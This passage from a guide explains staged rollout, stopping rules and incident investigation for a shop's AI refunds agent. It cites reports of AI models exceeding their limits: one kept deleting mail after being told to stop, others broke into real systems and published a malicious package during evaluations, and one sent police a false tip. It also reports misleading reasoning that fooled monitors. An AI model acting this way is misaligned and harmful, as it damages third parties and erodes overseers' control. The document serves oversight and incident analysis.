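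| Ledger reconciled | Matching ledger, gateway and payment records for the test refunds, and an explanation of every unmatched refund in the latest production check | A high average coverage figure |
| Owner on call | The names and hours of the owner and deputy, and a test alert that one of them answered in time | A shared mailbox |
| Revocation rehearsed | The measured time from the decision to revoke a test credential to the first refused request | A written procedure |
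| Rollback ready | A record of a switch from version 15 to version 14, followed by a correct test refund | A saved copy of version 14 |

The reviewer should read the failed tests as well as the total, because four wrong payments would be a reason to reject the release, while four unnecessary approval requests are a nuisance. A ledger that records all 200 test runs may still lose an occasional run, as with the seeded refunds.

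The revocation test should use the same type of credential and the same steps as production. If the shop plans to stop a Foundry agent by disabling it, the test would show whether disabling works. If it doesn't, the shop can practise removing the agent's permissions instead.

The shop can return to version 14 only if the gateway still accepts refund calls that contain an amount and version 14's payment key still works. Going back would also restore the old policy, including its loophole for split refunds. If the shop wants to combine version 14's software with the new policy, it should test that combination beforehand and give it its own version number. On LiveKit, the shop couldn't rehearse the switch in a test deployment because, according to Dwyer, only production supports rollback. It would need to practise on production at a quiet time.

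If the manager approves the release without evidence for one of these items, the release record should include the reason, the name of the person responsible for providing the missing evidence, and a deadline.

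## Expanding a production rollout in stages

The support manager has approved version 15, but its 200 test runs used invented requests, and real customers will send messages that nobody at the shop thought of. The shop therefore introduces the new version in stages instead of giving it all 412 monthly refunds at once, so that an early fault affects few customers and little money.

### Share of work and extent of permission

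The shop can limit version 15 in two ways. It can set the version's share of requests, with version 14 handling the rest, and it can set what version 15 may do with a request, such as how much it may refund without a person's approval. Neither limit can replace the other. An agent with 1% of the requests and no refund limit could pay out £10,000 in a single call, but without permission to pay it couldn't pay out anything, even if it handled every request.

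| Stage | Share of work | Permission | Most it could refund without approval in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | A copy of every request | Propose refunds only | £0 |
| Approved actions | 10% | Up to £100 per order, with a person approving every refund | £0 |
| Canary | 10% | Up to £20 per order without approval | £820 |
| More work | 50% | Up to £20 per order without approval | £4,120 |
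| Wider permission | 50% | Up to £100 per order without approval | £20,600 |
| Full release | 100% | Up to £100 per order without approval | £41,200 |

A canary is a new version that receives a small share of real work before it receives the rest. The last column assumes one refund per request. An agent stuck in a loop could make many more, so the gateway also needs a daily limit on total refunds, perhaps £100 during the canary.

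From the canary onwards, each step changes only one of the two limits. If wrong refunds become more common when the share rises from 10% to 50%, the shop knows that a higher refund limit isn't the cause.

Version 15's policy allows £100 per order throughout the rollout, because changing the policy would create a new version. The gateway separately applies the lower rollout limit, and the ledger records both limits for each call.

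The shop should use the order number to assign each order to one version, instead of choosing a version for each request. Otherwise version 14 could refund £80 on an order and version 15 another £40, exceeding the limit per order unless the gateway added up both versions' refunds. Staff shouldn't choose the version either, since they may give version 15 the easy cases.

### Shadow runs

In a shadow run, the new version works out what it would do with a real request while the old version does the work. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, puts this stage after offline and simulated tests and before a limited canary. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends it for high-risk uses of language models in clinical and research software. When Dana asks for a refund, the shadow run works as follows:

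1. The support application sends the request to both versions, which have separate run identifiers.
2. Version 15 looks up the order with a credential that can only read data.
3. When version 15 calls the refund tool, the gateway records the call, checks it against the limits and returns an invented reply. It doesn't contact the payment service.
4. The ledger marks the run as "shadow", so that reconciliation doesn't look for a payment.
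5. A program compares the two versions' refunds, and the accounts team examines every difference.

If version 14 pays the customer before version 15 looks up the order, version 15 will see the payment and correctly propose nothing. Version 15 should therefore read a copy of the order saved at the time of Dana's request.

The invented reply should look real, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently. More generally, the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release tests indicate that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

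Version 14 is a poor standard for judging version 15, since it may have caused the £80 refund. A disagreement between them may mean that version 15 corrected a mistake. Both versions may also be wrong when they agree, for example because they rely on the same lookup agent, so the accounts team should compare some of the matching refunds with the warehouse's own list of returned goods.

There is some evidence that shadow runs find faults that earlier tests miss. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) reports experiments on embodied agents, which control a physical or simulated body. In each repetition, shadow runs revealed 17 cases of drift from policy and eight of unstable retries that isolated tests had missed. The isolated tests found none of the retry faults, but they found every case in which an agent had become worse at recovering from errors. The shop needs both kinds of test too, though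 its shadow runs would probably miss retry faults because a payment request can't time out if the gateway never sends it. The gateway would have to simulate some timeouts to expose those faults.

The shadow copy also can't get answers to its questions. If version 15 asks Dana which of two kettles the customer returned, nobody replies. The shop should count these runs separately, not as successes.

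### Approving refunds one by one

Version 15 now makes real payments, but a person approves each one. At 10% of the work, there are about 41 refunds a month to review, or two per working day, which is few enough to check properly. Unlike the shadow run, this stage tests the production key, the payment service's real replies and the messages customers receive.

Evidence from coding agents suggests that people pay less attention to approvals as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from late 2025 to early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

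Anthropic interprets this as people switching from approving each step to watching for problems. That is plausible for coding, where a turn may last many minutes and a user can often undo a change. Watching for problems would work badly for refunds, because the gateway pays within about a second of the call. The figures may also partly reflect preference, since Claude Code asks for approval by default and experienced users know how to change the setting.

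Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). Because a high approval rate could simply mean that most commands are safe, the company tested whether people catch dangerous ones. It hired 1,053 testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The share who refused was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

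Anthropic used these results to justify making the automated check the default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less at stake than a manager approving real refunds. But even the early figure is low enough to worry a shop that relies on approvals. The same article reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are asked to approve but only 3% of individual prompts. People may look harder at a few large decisions than at many small ones, although plans also give them more to disagree with.

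An agent's suggestion can also sway a careful reviewer. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts chose, 86% of the time, the option the agent had been assigned to favour. Judgment calls like these often have several reasonable answers, so following the agent wasn't necessarily a mistake. A refund usually has one right amount, so the approver should check it more independently by entering the returned items from the warehouse list before the screen displays version 15's proposal.

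The shop should also plant some wrong proposals, using orders it places itself, and count how many the approver refuses. If the approver accepts several of them, a month without refusals is weak evidence that version 15's proposals are correct.

### Moving to the next stage

Before each step, the support manager checks the ledger for specific evidence:

| Step | What the ledger must show first |
|---|---|
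| From shadow run to approved actions | A shadow run for every request that version 14 handled, an explanation of every difference, and no payment under version 15's key |
| From approved actions to canary | An approval of the exact refund before every payment, a matching line in the payment log, and the approver's answer to each planted error |
| From canary to more work | No unauthorised action, no unexplained payment, and a checked amount for every refund made without approval |
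| From more work to wider permission | The same results at the higher volume, including the busiest days, and enough approved refunds between £20 and £100 to judge the larger amounts |
| From wider permission to full release | Checked results for refunds between £20 and £100 that nobody approved in advance |

*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes five support agents that Nubank, a financial company, releases in stages. Nubank first tests each new version offline, on real or simulated conversations. If the results are stable or better, it runs an A/B test, in which some customers get the new version and others the old one. In the A/B test of the card-delivery agent, customer satisfaction rose by 37 percentage points, and the share of requests resolved without a person rose by 29 points. Offline results correlated strongly with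 live ones.

This suggests that good offline tests can predict how an agent performs with customers. But satisfaction is the wrong measure for a refunds agent, because a customer who is refunded £80 for a £30 kettle may be satisfied. Gupta and colleagues also point out that an agent can raise satisfaction by passing hard cases to people. Version 15 could appear accurate by asking for approval whenever a return is complicated, so the shop should also count its approval requests. Live tests also reveal faults outside the agent's instructions. One Nubank agent resolved slightly fewer requests by itself because some calls to the model failed.

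Rollout advice written for busy services doesn't suit a small shop. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends giving a new version 5–10% of traffic and watching it for 24 to 48 hours. At 412 refunds a month, a new version with 10% of traffic would handle about three refunds in 48 hours. The shop should instead run each stage until a set number of refunds have been checked, with a minimum time long enough to include a weekend and a sale.

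A larger workload can itself cause a failure. SmarterArticles' commentary *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes how Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected the OpenClaw assistant to a real inbox after it had worked well on a test inbox for weeks. Yue told it to suggest deletions but wait for permission. The real inbox was much larger, and the instruction to wait seems to have been lost when the software condensed the mail to fit the model's working memory. The assistant began deleting messages.

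### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose version 15 completes *n* runs without a wrong refund. If each run fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which for large *n* is approximately:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If the true error rate were higher than this bound, a clean record would have less than a 5% chance. After 300 clean runs, the bound is about 1%. After the canary's 41 refunds, it is about 7%, so a clean month can't rule out an error rate of one wrong refund in 15. For a shop this small, the canary mainly finds faults in the connections between systems and limits their cost.

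Detecting rare failures takes far more runs. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs has a 39% chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰) of appearing at least once in 500 runs. The shop would need about 3,000 runs, more than seven months of refunds, for a 95% chance of seeing it.

To find out whether version 15 makes fewer errors than version 14, the shop has to compare two rates. The approximate number of runs for each version is:

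n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

For error rates of 2% and 4%, this gives about 1,140 runs per version. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so two equally good versions would appear different in one comparison out of 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the comparison would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. If the two versions split the work equally, each would take five and a half months to reach 1,140 runs. If version 15 ran as a canary with 10% of the work, it would take more than two years.

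The shadow run can shorten this because both versions handle the same requests, and only requests that one version gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison. In the best case, the worse version fails on every request the better one fails on, plus some others, and about 400 requests are enough, or roughly one month's work. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the shop still needs about 1,140 requests.

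These figures assume that runs are independent, the failure rate is constant, the number of runs is fixed beforehand, and the check detects every failure. Real rollouts usually violate some of these assumptions.

Similar cases make a sample less informative than its size suggests. Version 15 paid no wrong amounts in 200 test runs, which would give a bound of 1.5% if the runs were independent. But the shop ran 50 requests four times each. If the four runs of a request always succeed or fail together, the shop has only 50 independent results and the bound is about 6%. In real work, too, if only 12 of 300 clean refunds were for partial returns, the bound for those is about 22%, even though the bound for refunds overall is 1%.

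Checking the data repeatedly also makes the figures less reliable. If the shop compares two equally good versions at five evenly spaced points, using a 5% significance level each time, it has about a 14% chance of finding a false difference at least once. Trying repeatedly for a clean record has a similar effect. A version that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of completing 300 clean runs, but a 22% chance of doing so at least once in five separate attempts.

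Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes freezing each candidate update before collecting the data that will decide its release. If developers then use those data to improve the candidate, they must test the new version on fresh data. Statisticians also have methods for checking results repeatedly, which require stronger evidence at each check than a single test would. Lonkar's framework is theoretical, and nobody has yet tried it on a deployed agent.

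Errors that approvers miss can matter even more. If approvers noticed only 13.6% of wrong refunds, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, 300 refunds without a reported error would put the upper bound on the error rate at about 7% instead of 1%. The shop can estimate its own detection rate from the share of planted errors its approvers catch.

A failure rate also doesn't measure the size of the damage. The shop can tolerate one failure in 1,000 if it costs £20, but not if it empties the shop's account. The shop can't run enough trials to rule out a rare disaster, so the gateway has to enforce limits that make one impossible or affordable. With a daily limit of £100 and daily reconciliation, a malfunctioning canary would cost the shop £100 or £200. If nobody checked until the end of the month, it could cost £3,000.

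### Regression tests during the rollout

A regression test checks whether a change has made something worse. The shop should repeat these tests throughout version 15's rollout, because the model or a connected system may change during that time.

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) explains that a test can't just compare an agent's output with one fixed answer, because the output varies between runs. A test can instead check properties that every correct run should have, such as a refund never exceeding the price of the returned items. It can also change the request and check that the result responds correctly. Changing the customer's name shouldn't affect the refund, and adding a second returned item shouldn't reduce it. Such methods exist for parts of an agent, but no comprehensive framework yet covers its model, instructions, tools, memory and surroundings together.

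Large regressions take few runs to detect. *AgentAssay* (2026) describes an invented agent that routes 93% of support tickets correctly on Monday and 71% on Wednesday, after the provider changes the model. By the formula above, about 44 runs before the change and 44 after would usually reveal this drop. The shop's 200 test runs are more than enough for that, but they would often miss a rise in errors from 2% to 4%.

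Small losses can also add up over several releases. If the shop accepts any version whose error rate is at most one percentage point above the previous version's, ten releases could raise the error rate by ten points. Lonkar therefore compares important abilities with a fixed reference version, and sets a separate limit on the total decline if the reference changes. The shop could compare each new version with version 14's test results for several releases.

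### A stopping rule for version 15

The shop should write its stopping rule before the rollout starts, because people who have spent months on a new version are good at finding reasons to continue. The rule might read:

> The gateway immediately blocks all refunds by version 15 after any unauthorised action. An unauthorised action is a payment outside its limits or without a required approval, a payment under its key that matches no run, or any attempt to use another program's credential or change its own permissions. The gateway sends all new requests to version 14 after the third wrong refund in a block of 100. A refund is wrong if version 15 had permission to make it but got the amount, order or customer wrong. Anyone in customer support or accounts may stop version 15, but only the support manager may restart it, after recording the cause.

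One unauthorised action is enough to stop the rollout because it shows that a control has failed, and the next one could be much larger. Good average performance can't make up for it, and Lonkar similarly treats tool permissions and required approvals as conditions that no task score can outweigh. But if version 15 requests £120 and the gateway refuses, the control has worked. That doesn't trigger a stop, though someone should review the run the same day.

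The threshold for ordinary errors has to balance false alarms against missed faults. If version 15's true error rate is 1%, it has about an 8% chance of three or more errors in 100 refunds. At a true rate of 5%, the chance is 88%. The shop can stop at the third error instead of waiting for the block to end without changing these probabilities, because a block that reaches three errors early would still have at least three at the end. Over five blocks, though, even a version with a 1% error rate has a 34% chance of at least one stop, which is acceptable if checking a false alarm takes only a few hours.

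Unusual behaviour can be worth investigating before any error appears. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) suggests rollback triggers such as data-leak alerts and abnormal patterns of tool calls. If version 15 normally makes four tool calls per refund and suddenly makes 12, someone should read a few traces. At first, the shop might treat the increase as a warning rather than roll back, since it doesn't yet know how much the number varies.

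The shop's staff have to be able to stop the agent even if it doesn't follow instructions. According to SmarterArticles, Yue told the assistant to stop, but it kept deleting, and Yue had to run to the computer to end the program. The staff should therefore have a button that changes a setting in the gateway, because a message asking version 15 to stop would work only if the faulty agent followed it.

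### What a rollback doesn't undo

To roll back, the shop sends new requests to version 14 again. This restores the old model, instructions, tools and limits, but it doesn't reverse refunds already paid. If version 15 refunded £80 instead of £30, the customer still has the extra £50 and any email confirming the refund.

Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the tool calls in its February 2026 study were irreversible. Almost half of the calls in the study were for software engineering, where developers can often restore an earlier file. A refunds agent mainly sends money to people who may not return it, so the shop can't rely on that low average to judge its own risk.

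After a rollback, the shop still has to deal with the work that version 15 started:

1. It lists version 15's unfinished runs, including refunds that are waiting for an approval or a parcel, and cancels their approvals.
2. It uses the version field in the ledger to find every refund that version 15 made while the fault could have been present, and checks each against the returned goods.
3. It pays customers who received too little. For those who received too much, it asks the payment company whether it can still cancel the refund, and otherwise decides whether to ask for the money back.
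4. It records each correction as a new ledger entry that refers to the original refund.

The unfinished runs could lead to double payment. Suppose version 15 refunds £30 and the shop stops it before it tells Dana. Dana asks again, and version 14 sends a second £30. Gupta and colleagues recommend making every action safe to repeat, which engineers call idempotency. The gateway could do this by using the order and returned items to identify each refund. If version 14 requested the same refund, the gateway would return the earlier result without paying again. Version 14's tool doesn't list items, so the gateway would have to find them in the returns record or hold the second request for a person to check.

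A rollback may not remove the fault. If the lookup agent is misreporting returned goods, version 14 will make the same mistake as version 15. In that case, the shop can leave the share of work unchanged and require approval for every payment by either version until it has repaired the lookup agent.

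## Investigating what an agent did

Suppose the £80 refund of 3 November had happened after the shop gave its refunds agent a separate key and set up the run ledger. The customer had returned only the £30 kettle. The accounts team finds the error on 30 November, while version 14 is still handling refunds. The shop should restrict the agent and save the evidence before anyone tries to repair the agent, because a repair may overwrite the part that failed.

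| Step | What the shop does | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Revoke or narrow the credential | Requires a person's approval for every refund by version 14 | Payment log, to check for refunds that match no run |
| 2. Preserve the records | Pauses deletion and copies the logs | Ledger, traces, gateway log, payment log |
| 3. Find every run by version 14 | Searches by agent version and by payment key | Ledger and payment log |
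| 4. Rebuild the sequence | Puts Dana's message, the lookups and the payment in order | Traces of both agents |
| 5. Compare it with the target systems | Checks what the agents reported against what the systems recorded | Payment log and order database |
| 6. Test the policy | Applies the rules in force on 3 November | Stored policy version |
| 7. Identify who granted the permission | Finds who asked for the refund and who approved the agent's limits | Delegated token, release record |
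| 8. Look for similar runs | Searches for the same fault elsewhere | Ledger, including other agents' runs |

### Restricting the agent and saving the evidence

If some refunds match no run, someone may have stolen the key, and the shop should revoke it at once. The £80 refund does match a run, so the support manager can leave the key active and have the gateway hold every refund for approval. Customers still get their money, and the agent's later runs may help explain the fault. The shop should record when the restriction began so that an auditor can understand why the agent's refunds changed on 30 November.

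Anthropic also stopped the activity first when it investigated its own models in 2026. Its reviews are unusually detailed, but they cover evaluations, in which a company tests a model, rather than agents in customer deployments. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began investigating on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. That same day, Anthropic found transcripts (its term for traces) in which Claude might have reached the internet, and it stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. It identified three incidents the next day and contacted the affected organisations on 27 July.

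The shop should pause deletion for all of version 14's runs, because it doesn't yet know which ones matter. It deletes messages after 90 days, so by 30 November it is deleting messages from the start of September. It should also ask the model provider and the payment company to keep their logs.

Some evidence, such as the lookup agent's settings or a product's price on the day, has no history unless someone saves it. The shop should copy these too, hash each file and send the list of hashes to its outside accountant. The investigators then work on copies and leave the originals alone.

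### Finding every run

The shop lists every run by version 14, including those that ended without a refund, and every payment made with version 14's key. It also uses parent run identifiers to find the lookup agent's runs. Searching only for the customer's order would find the £80 refund but not the runs that might explain it.

Anthropic's first search shows how much depends on this list. The July review covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which the company thought Claude could have reached the internet. The three incidents involved six of those runs. In each, Claude was doing a "capture-the-flag" exercise, in which a model tries to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve hidden data. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and Claude broke into real organisations' systems.

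In a September assessment, Anthropic reported that its July search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. The company had relied on an AI agent for the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Staff found the missing set in August while collecting transcripts for METR, which was preparing an independent investigation. One of these transcripts revealed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside organisations' systems in January 2026.

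A much wider search later found no other incident as serious as these four. The July reviewers therefore seem to have missed nothing comparable in the runs they checked, and the problem was the list of runs.

If every run had carried a label for its environment and network access, Anthropic could have produced the list with a simple query. But a label copied from the prompt or the intended configuration would have said "no internet" for the very runs that mattered. The shop should therefore store the access it meant to allow separately from the connections that its firewall observed:

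```json
{
  "environment": "refunds-production-2",
  "environment_built_by": "shop",
  "network_allowed": ["orders", "refund-gateway"],
  "network_observed": ["orders", "refund-gateway", "203.0.113.7"]
}
```

The unexpected address in the last line gives an investigator a reason to open this run even if nobody has complained. The field recording who built the environment would have helped Anthropic too. Irregular, an outside company, had built the evaluations in all four incidents, so after finding the first three, the reviewers could have used that field to list every other run in Irregular's environments.

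### Rebuilding the £80 refund

The shop now reconstructs the run from several systems:

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 14:05:50 | Dana asks for a £30 refund for the kettle on order 4417 | Refunds agent's trace |
| 14:06:02 | The refunds agent starts the lookup agent | Ledger |
| 14:06:09 | The order database returns a list with one returned item, the kettle | Database log |
| 14:06:15 | The lookup agent reports that the customer returned the whole order | Lookup agent's trace |
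| 14:07:01 | The refunds agent requests £80 | Ledger and gateway log |
| 14:07:02 | The payment service pays £80 | Payment log |

Each system has its own clock. If the database's clock ran ten seconds fast, the lookup agent would appear to report the result before receiving it. The investigators should therefore order events by the links between records where they can, and use timestamps for the rest.

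The ledger and the payment log show the same amount, so comparing only those two would not reveal the error. The first discrepancy is between the order database and the lookup agent's report. An investigator has to check the systems that an agent read as well as those it changed.

This makes the lookup agent's report the likely cause, but version 14 also had Dana's message, which said £30. To test whether the report caused the £80 request, the shop can restart version 14 from a copy of the run saved just before that request. It does this 20 times with the original report and 20 times with a corrected one, because a single repetition would be weak evidence. During the test, the gateway returns invented replies and pays nothing. If version 14 requests £80 in 19 of the 20 repetitions with the original report and £30 in the other 21, the report very probably caused the error.

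Anthropic used this method, called resampling, on its own incidents. It warns that edited records and simulated replies can't perfectly reproduce the original conditions, and that a model may continue a mistake it began before the restart point. The shop should run the test soon, because the provider may replace the model.

Anthropic researchers also inserted a reminder into one incident's transcript, telling Claude Mythos 5 to interact only with the systems named in its task. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of repetitions when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. So finding Dana's "£30" near the start of a long run doesn't show that it still had much influence at the end. If the agent's software condenses long runs to fit the model's working memory, the shop also needs the condensed text, because that is what the model read.

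### Testing the rules and tracing the permission

The shop applies `refund-policy-37`, the version in force on 3 November. The £80 refund complied with the approval rule but broke the rule on returned goods, because the lookup agent's report was false. The investigators should record both the breach and the false report, because the breach means the shop paid money it didn't owe, and the false report suggests that a tighter instruction to the refunds agent wouldn't have helped.

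Three people had a part in the permission. Dana asked for £30, so Dana's authority doesn't explain the other £50. The support manager approved version 14's scope and its £100 limit. Somebody else approved the lookup agent, perhaps for a use where a mistake would do no harm. These three can say what they expected each agent to do, though granting a permission doesn't by itself put them at fault.

Sometimes an investigation finds that nobody decided to grant the access. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had chosen to connect the exercises to the internet or knew that they were connected. Anthropic attributed the connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompts also set no limits on where Claude could look for the hidden data. In its July report, Anthropic said it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible. This avoids a long argument but doesn't settle who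 should have checked the connection. The shop can prevent a similar dispute by naming one person to verify each environment's network access.

### Why recorded reasoning doesn't prove a motive

The trace may contain a sentence such as "The customer returned everything, so the refund is £80". That sentence may not show what the agent believed, though an investigator could be tempted to report it as a belief. Anthropic made a similar claim in July and withdrew it in September.

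The July report said Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. It described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, the model's tendency to act as its developers intend. The main evidence was Claude's recorded reasoning, in which it regularly called the internet a simulation. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

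The company had changed its mind mainly because of Claude Mythos 5. In one exercise, this model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result the model had received during the run, one at a time. The copies classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system. During the run, the model's reasoning had clearly identified such signs in only 1% of its actions.

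The researchers then tested whether the model's stated belief affected its actions. They restarted it just before it committed to publishing the package and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of repetitions in which it wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of repetitions, much as before. It abandoned that route to publication only when the results included an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of repetitions.

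These results are evidence against the explanation that Mythos 5 acted as it did simply because it thought the internet was fake, but they don't prove that it knew the truth and lied. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and considers its readings of the model's internal state inconclusive. Anthropic describes the behaviour as a combination of recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing.

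Questioning the model afterwards has similar limits. Mythos 5 admitted possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers to ordinary follow-up questions, but in 27% when the researchers described the answer as a private note. SecurityWeek reported that the older model in the January incident consistently said it had believed its actions were part of the test. A consistent answer could be honest, or the model could be producing a plausible account from the same transcript the investigators have.

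A single good outcome can also mislead investigators. In one of the July incidents, an internal research model stopped after recognising a real company, which Anthropic had taken as an encouraging sign. When researchers restarted the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of repetitions.

Biased reasoning can also mislead a reviewer. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. If the shop uses an AI model to review traces, the shop should first give it only the tool calls and results, and add the reasoning after it has reached a conclusion. In the incident report, the shop can write that the agent's reasoning "stated" that the customer had returned everything, but it needs the comparison with the database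 and the repeated runs to determine whether this explains the refund.

### How well software finds the failing step

An investigator can rebuild one refund by hand, but the Mythos 5 run contained 1,881 actions. An investigator with many long runs will want software to find the mistake.

The Who&When benchmark, which Shaokun Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, is an early measure of how well language models can trace a failure to its cause by reading logs. It contains logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, people identified the decisive step, which is the earliest one whose correction would have led to success, and the agent that took it. The models' best accuracy was about 54% for the agent and 14% for the step.

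At that accuracy, software asked to explain the £80 refund would name the wrong step about six times out of seven. Models have improved greatly since then, so these figures don't show how accurate a current model would be. The shop can test one by planting faults in copies of old runs, such as a false list of returned goods, and counting how often the model finds them. It should treat the model's answer as a suggestion of where to look first, and check it by correcting that step and repeating the run.

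Accuracy also depends on what the logs record. In Who&When, the models could read which agent had produced each message. That information is often lost when a run crosses several companies, or when someone copies an agent's output into an email or a support ticket.

### When the logs are missing

In 2026, Nian and colleagues tested implicit execution tracing on this harder problem. The method adds a faint statistical pattern, which depends on a secret key, to each agent's choice of words. An auditor with the register of keys can scan the finished text, find where the pattern changes and infer which agent wrote each part.

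The experiments used groups of four to six agents, arranged in a chain, a star or a tree. The method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent, and the passages it recovered overlapped with the true ones by 81% to 84%. It also recovered most of the order in which one agent's text followed another's.

When the researchers removed all agent identifiers, attribution accuracy fell sharply to between 21.5% and 24.5%, compared with 0% to 4.2% for other methods. Nian and colleagues call this non-trivial, but choosing at random among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time. The comparison with chance may be unfair, since the other methods scored well below it, which suggests that the measure requires more than naming an agent. Even so, a method that is wrong more than three times out of four is too unreliable to hold anyone responsible.

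The method also has to be in place before the agents write anything, and it requires control over how the model chooses words, which a company that uses a provider's model normally doesn't have. It can identify which agent wrote a passage, but it can't show which agent made a payment or instructed another, check whether a rule was followed, or repair an altered record. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't replace good logs.

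For the shop, other systems' records are a better source. If the lookup agent's trace is missing, the order database may still have the query, and the refunds agent's trace should contain the reply. Together they would show that the reply was wrong, but not why. If both traces are missing, the shop can still prove that it overpaid by £50, but it should record the cause as unknown.

### Looking for similar runs

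The fault was in the lookup agent, so the shop has to search beyond version 14. Any agent that used `lookup-agent-v3` may have received a false report, including agents that don't handle refunds.

Anthropic's wider search covered about 481 million transcripts, including cybersecurity tests, many other evaluations, training runs and the logs of agents that other agents had started. The first stage looked for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those in the second stage. The search found all four known incidents again, which is a useful check but a fairly easy one, because the people who designed the search already knew about them.

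The shop's first stage can be a short, ordinary program that compares every refund with the warehouse's list of returned goods and flags any refund that exceeds the value of those goods. A person then reads the flagged runs. Before relying on the program, the shop should check that it flags the £80 refund and a few invented variations, such as an overpayment split into two refunds, and correct it if it misses any.

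None of this requires new records, and the shop could have run the same program every night in November. Anthropic had the same problem on a larger scale. It had stored the transcript of the January incident for about seven months before anyone found the attack. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that it monitored some high-risk evaluations, a few of them in real time, but generally ran automated reviews only on a sample of transcripts afterwards. The affected organisations that Anthropic reached in July hadn't noticed the intrusions either.

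Random samples often miss rare events. Six of the 141,006 runs in the July review involved an attack on a real organisation. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample about 47%. Sampling works much better when a fault is common. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. A random sample of ten transcripts would have had a 93% chance of including at least one of the nine. The shop should therefore run simple automatic checks on every refund and have a person read a sample, since a person may notice problems the checks weren't written to catch.

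The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that reporting rules can discourage companies from reading their logs. Duties to report incidents begin when a company knows about them, so a company that stores its logs but never reads them may have nothing to report. An auditor should ask how long the company keeps its logs, when someone last searched them, and what that person was looking for.

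### The false police tip

A search for one kind of fault can miss others. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder through a web form. A search for attacks on computer systems could easily miss this. The report also covers cases such as Claude working around restrictions to reach data behind a fee. Anthropic considers all of these much less severe than the break-ins.

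The model's task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but didn't prohibit submitting forms. The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched "the description", although the page contained no description. No program could have tested the run against the rule on destructive submissions, because deciding whether a false tip is "destructive" takes judgement, but a rule against submitting any form would have been easy to check.

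| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 July | The model submits the tip |
| 28 September | Anthropic finds it in its test logs |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report |

The date of discovery comes from Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic contacted them. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that the site had never forwarded it. Because a public form requires no credential, only Anthropic's logs could connect the tip to Claude.

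The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip after it was submitted and another nine to tell the police, 81 days in total. Faster notification alone would have shortened the delay by at most nine days. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

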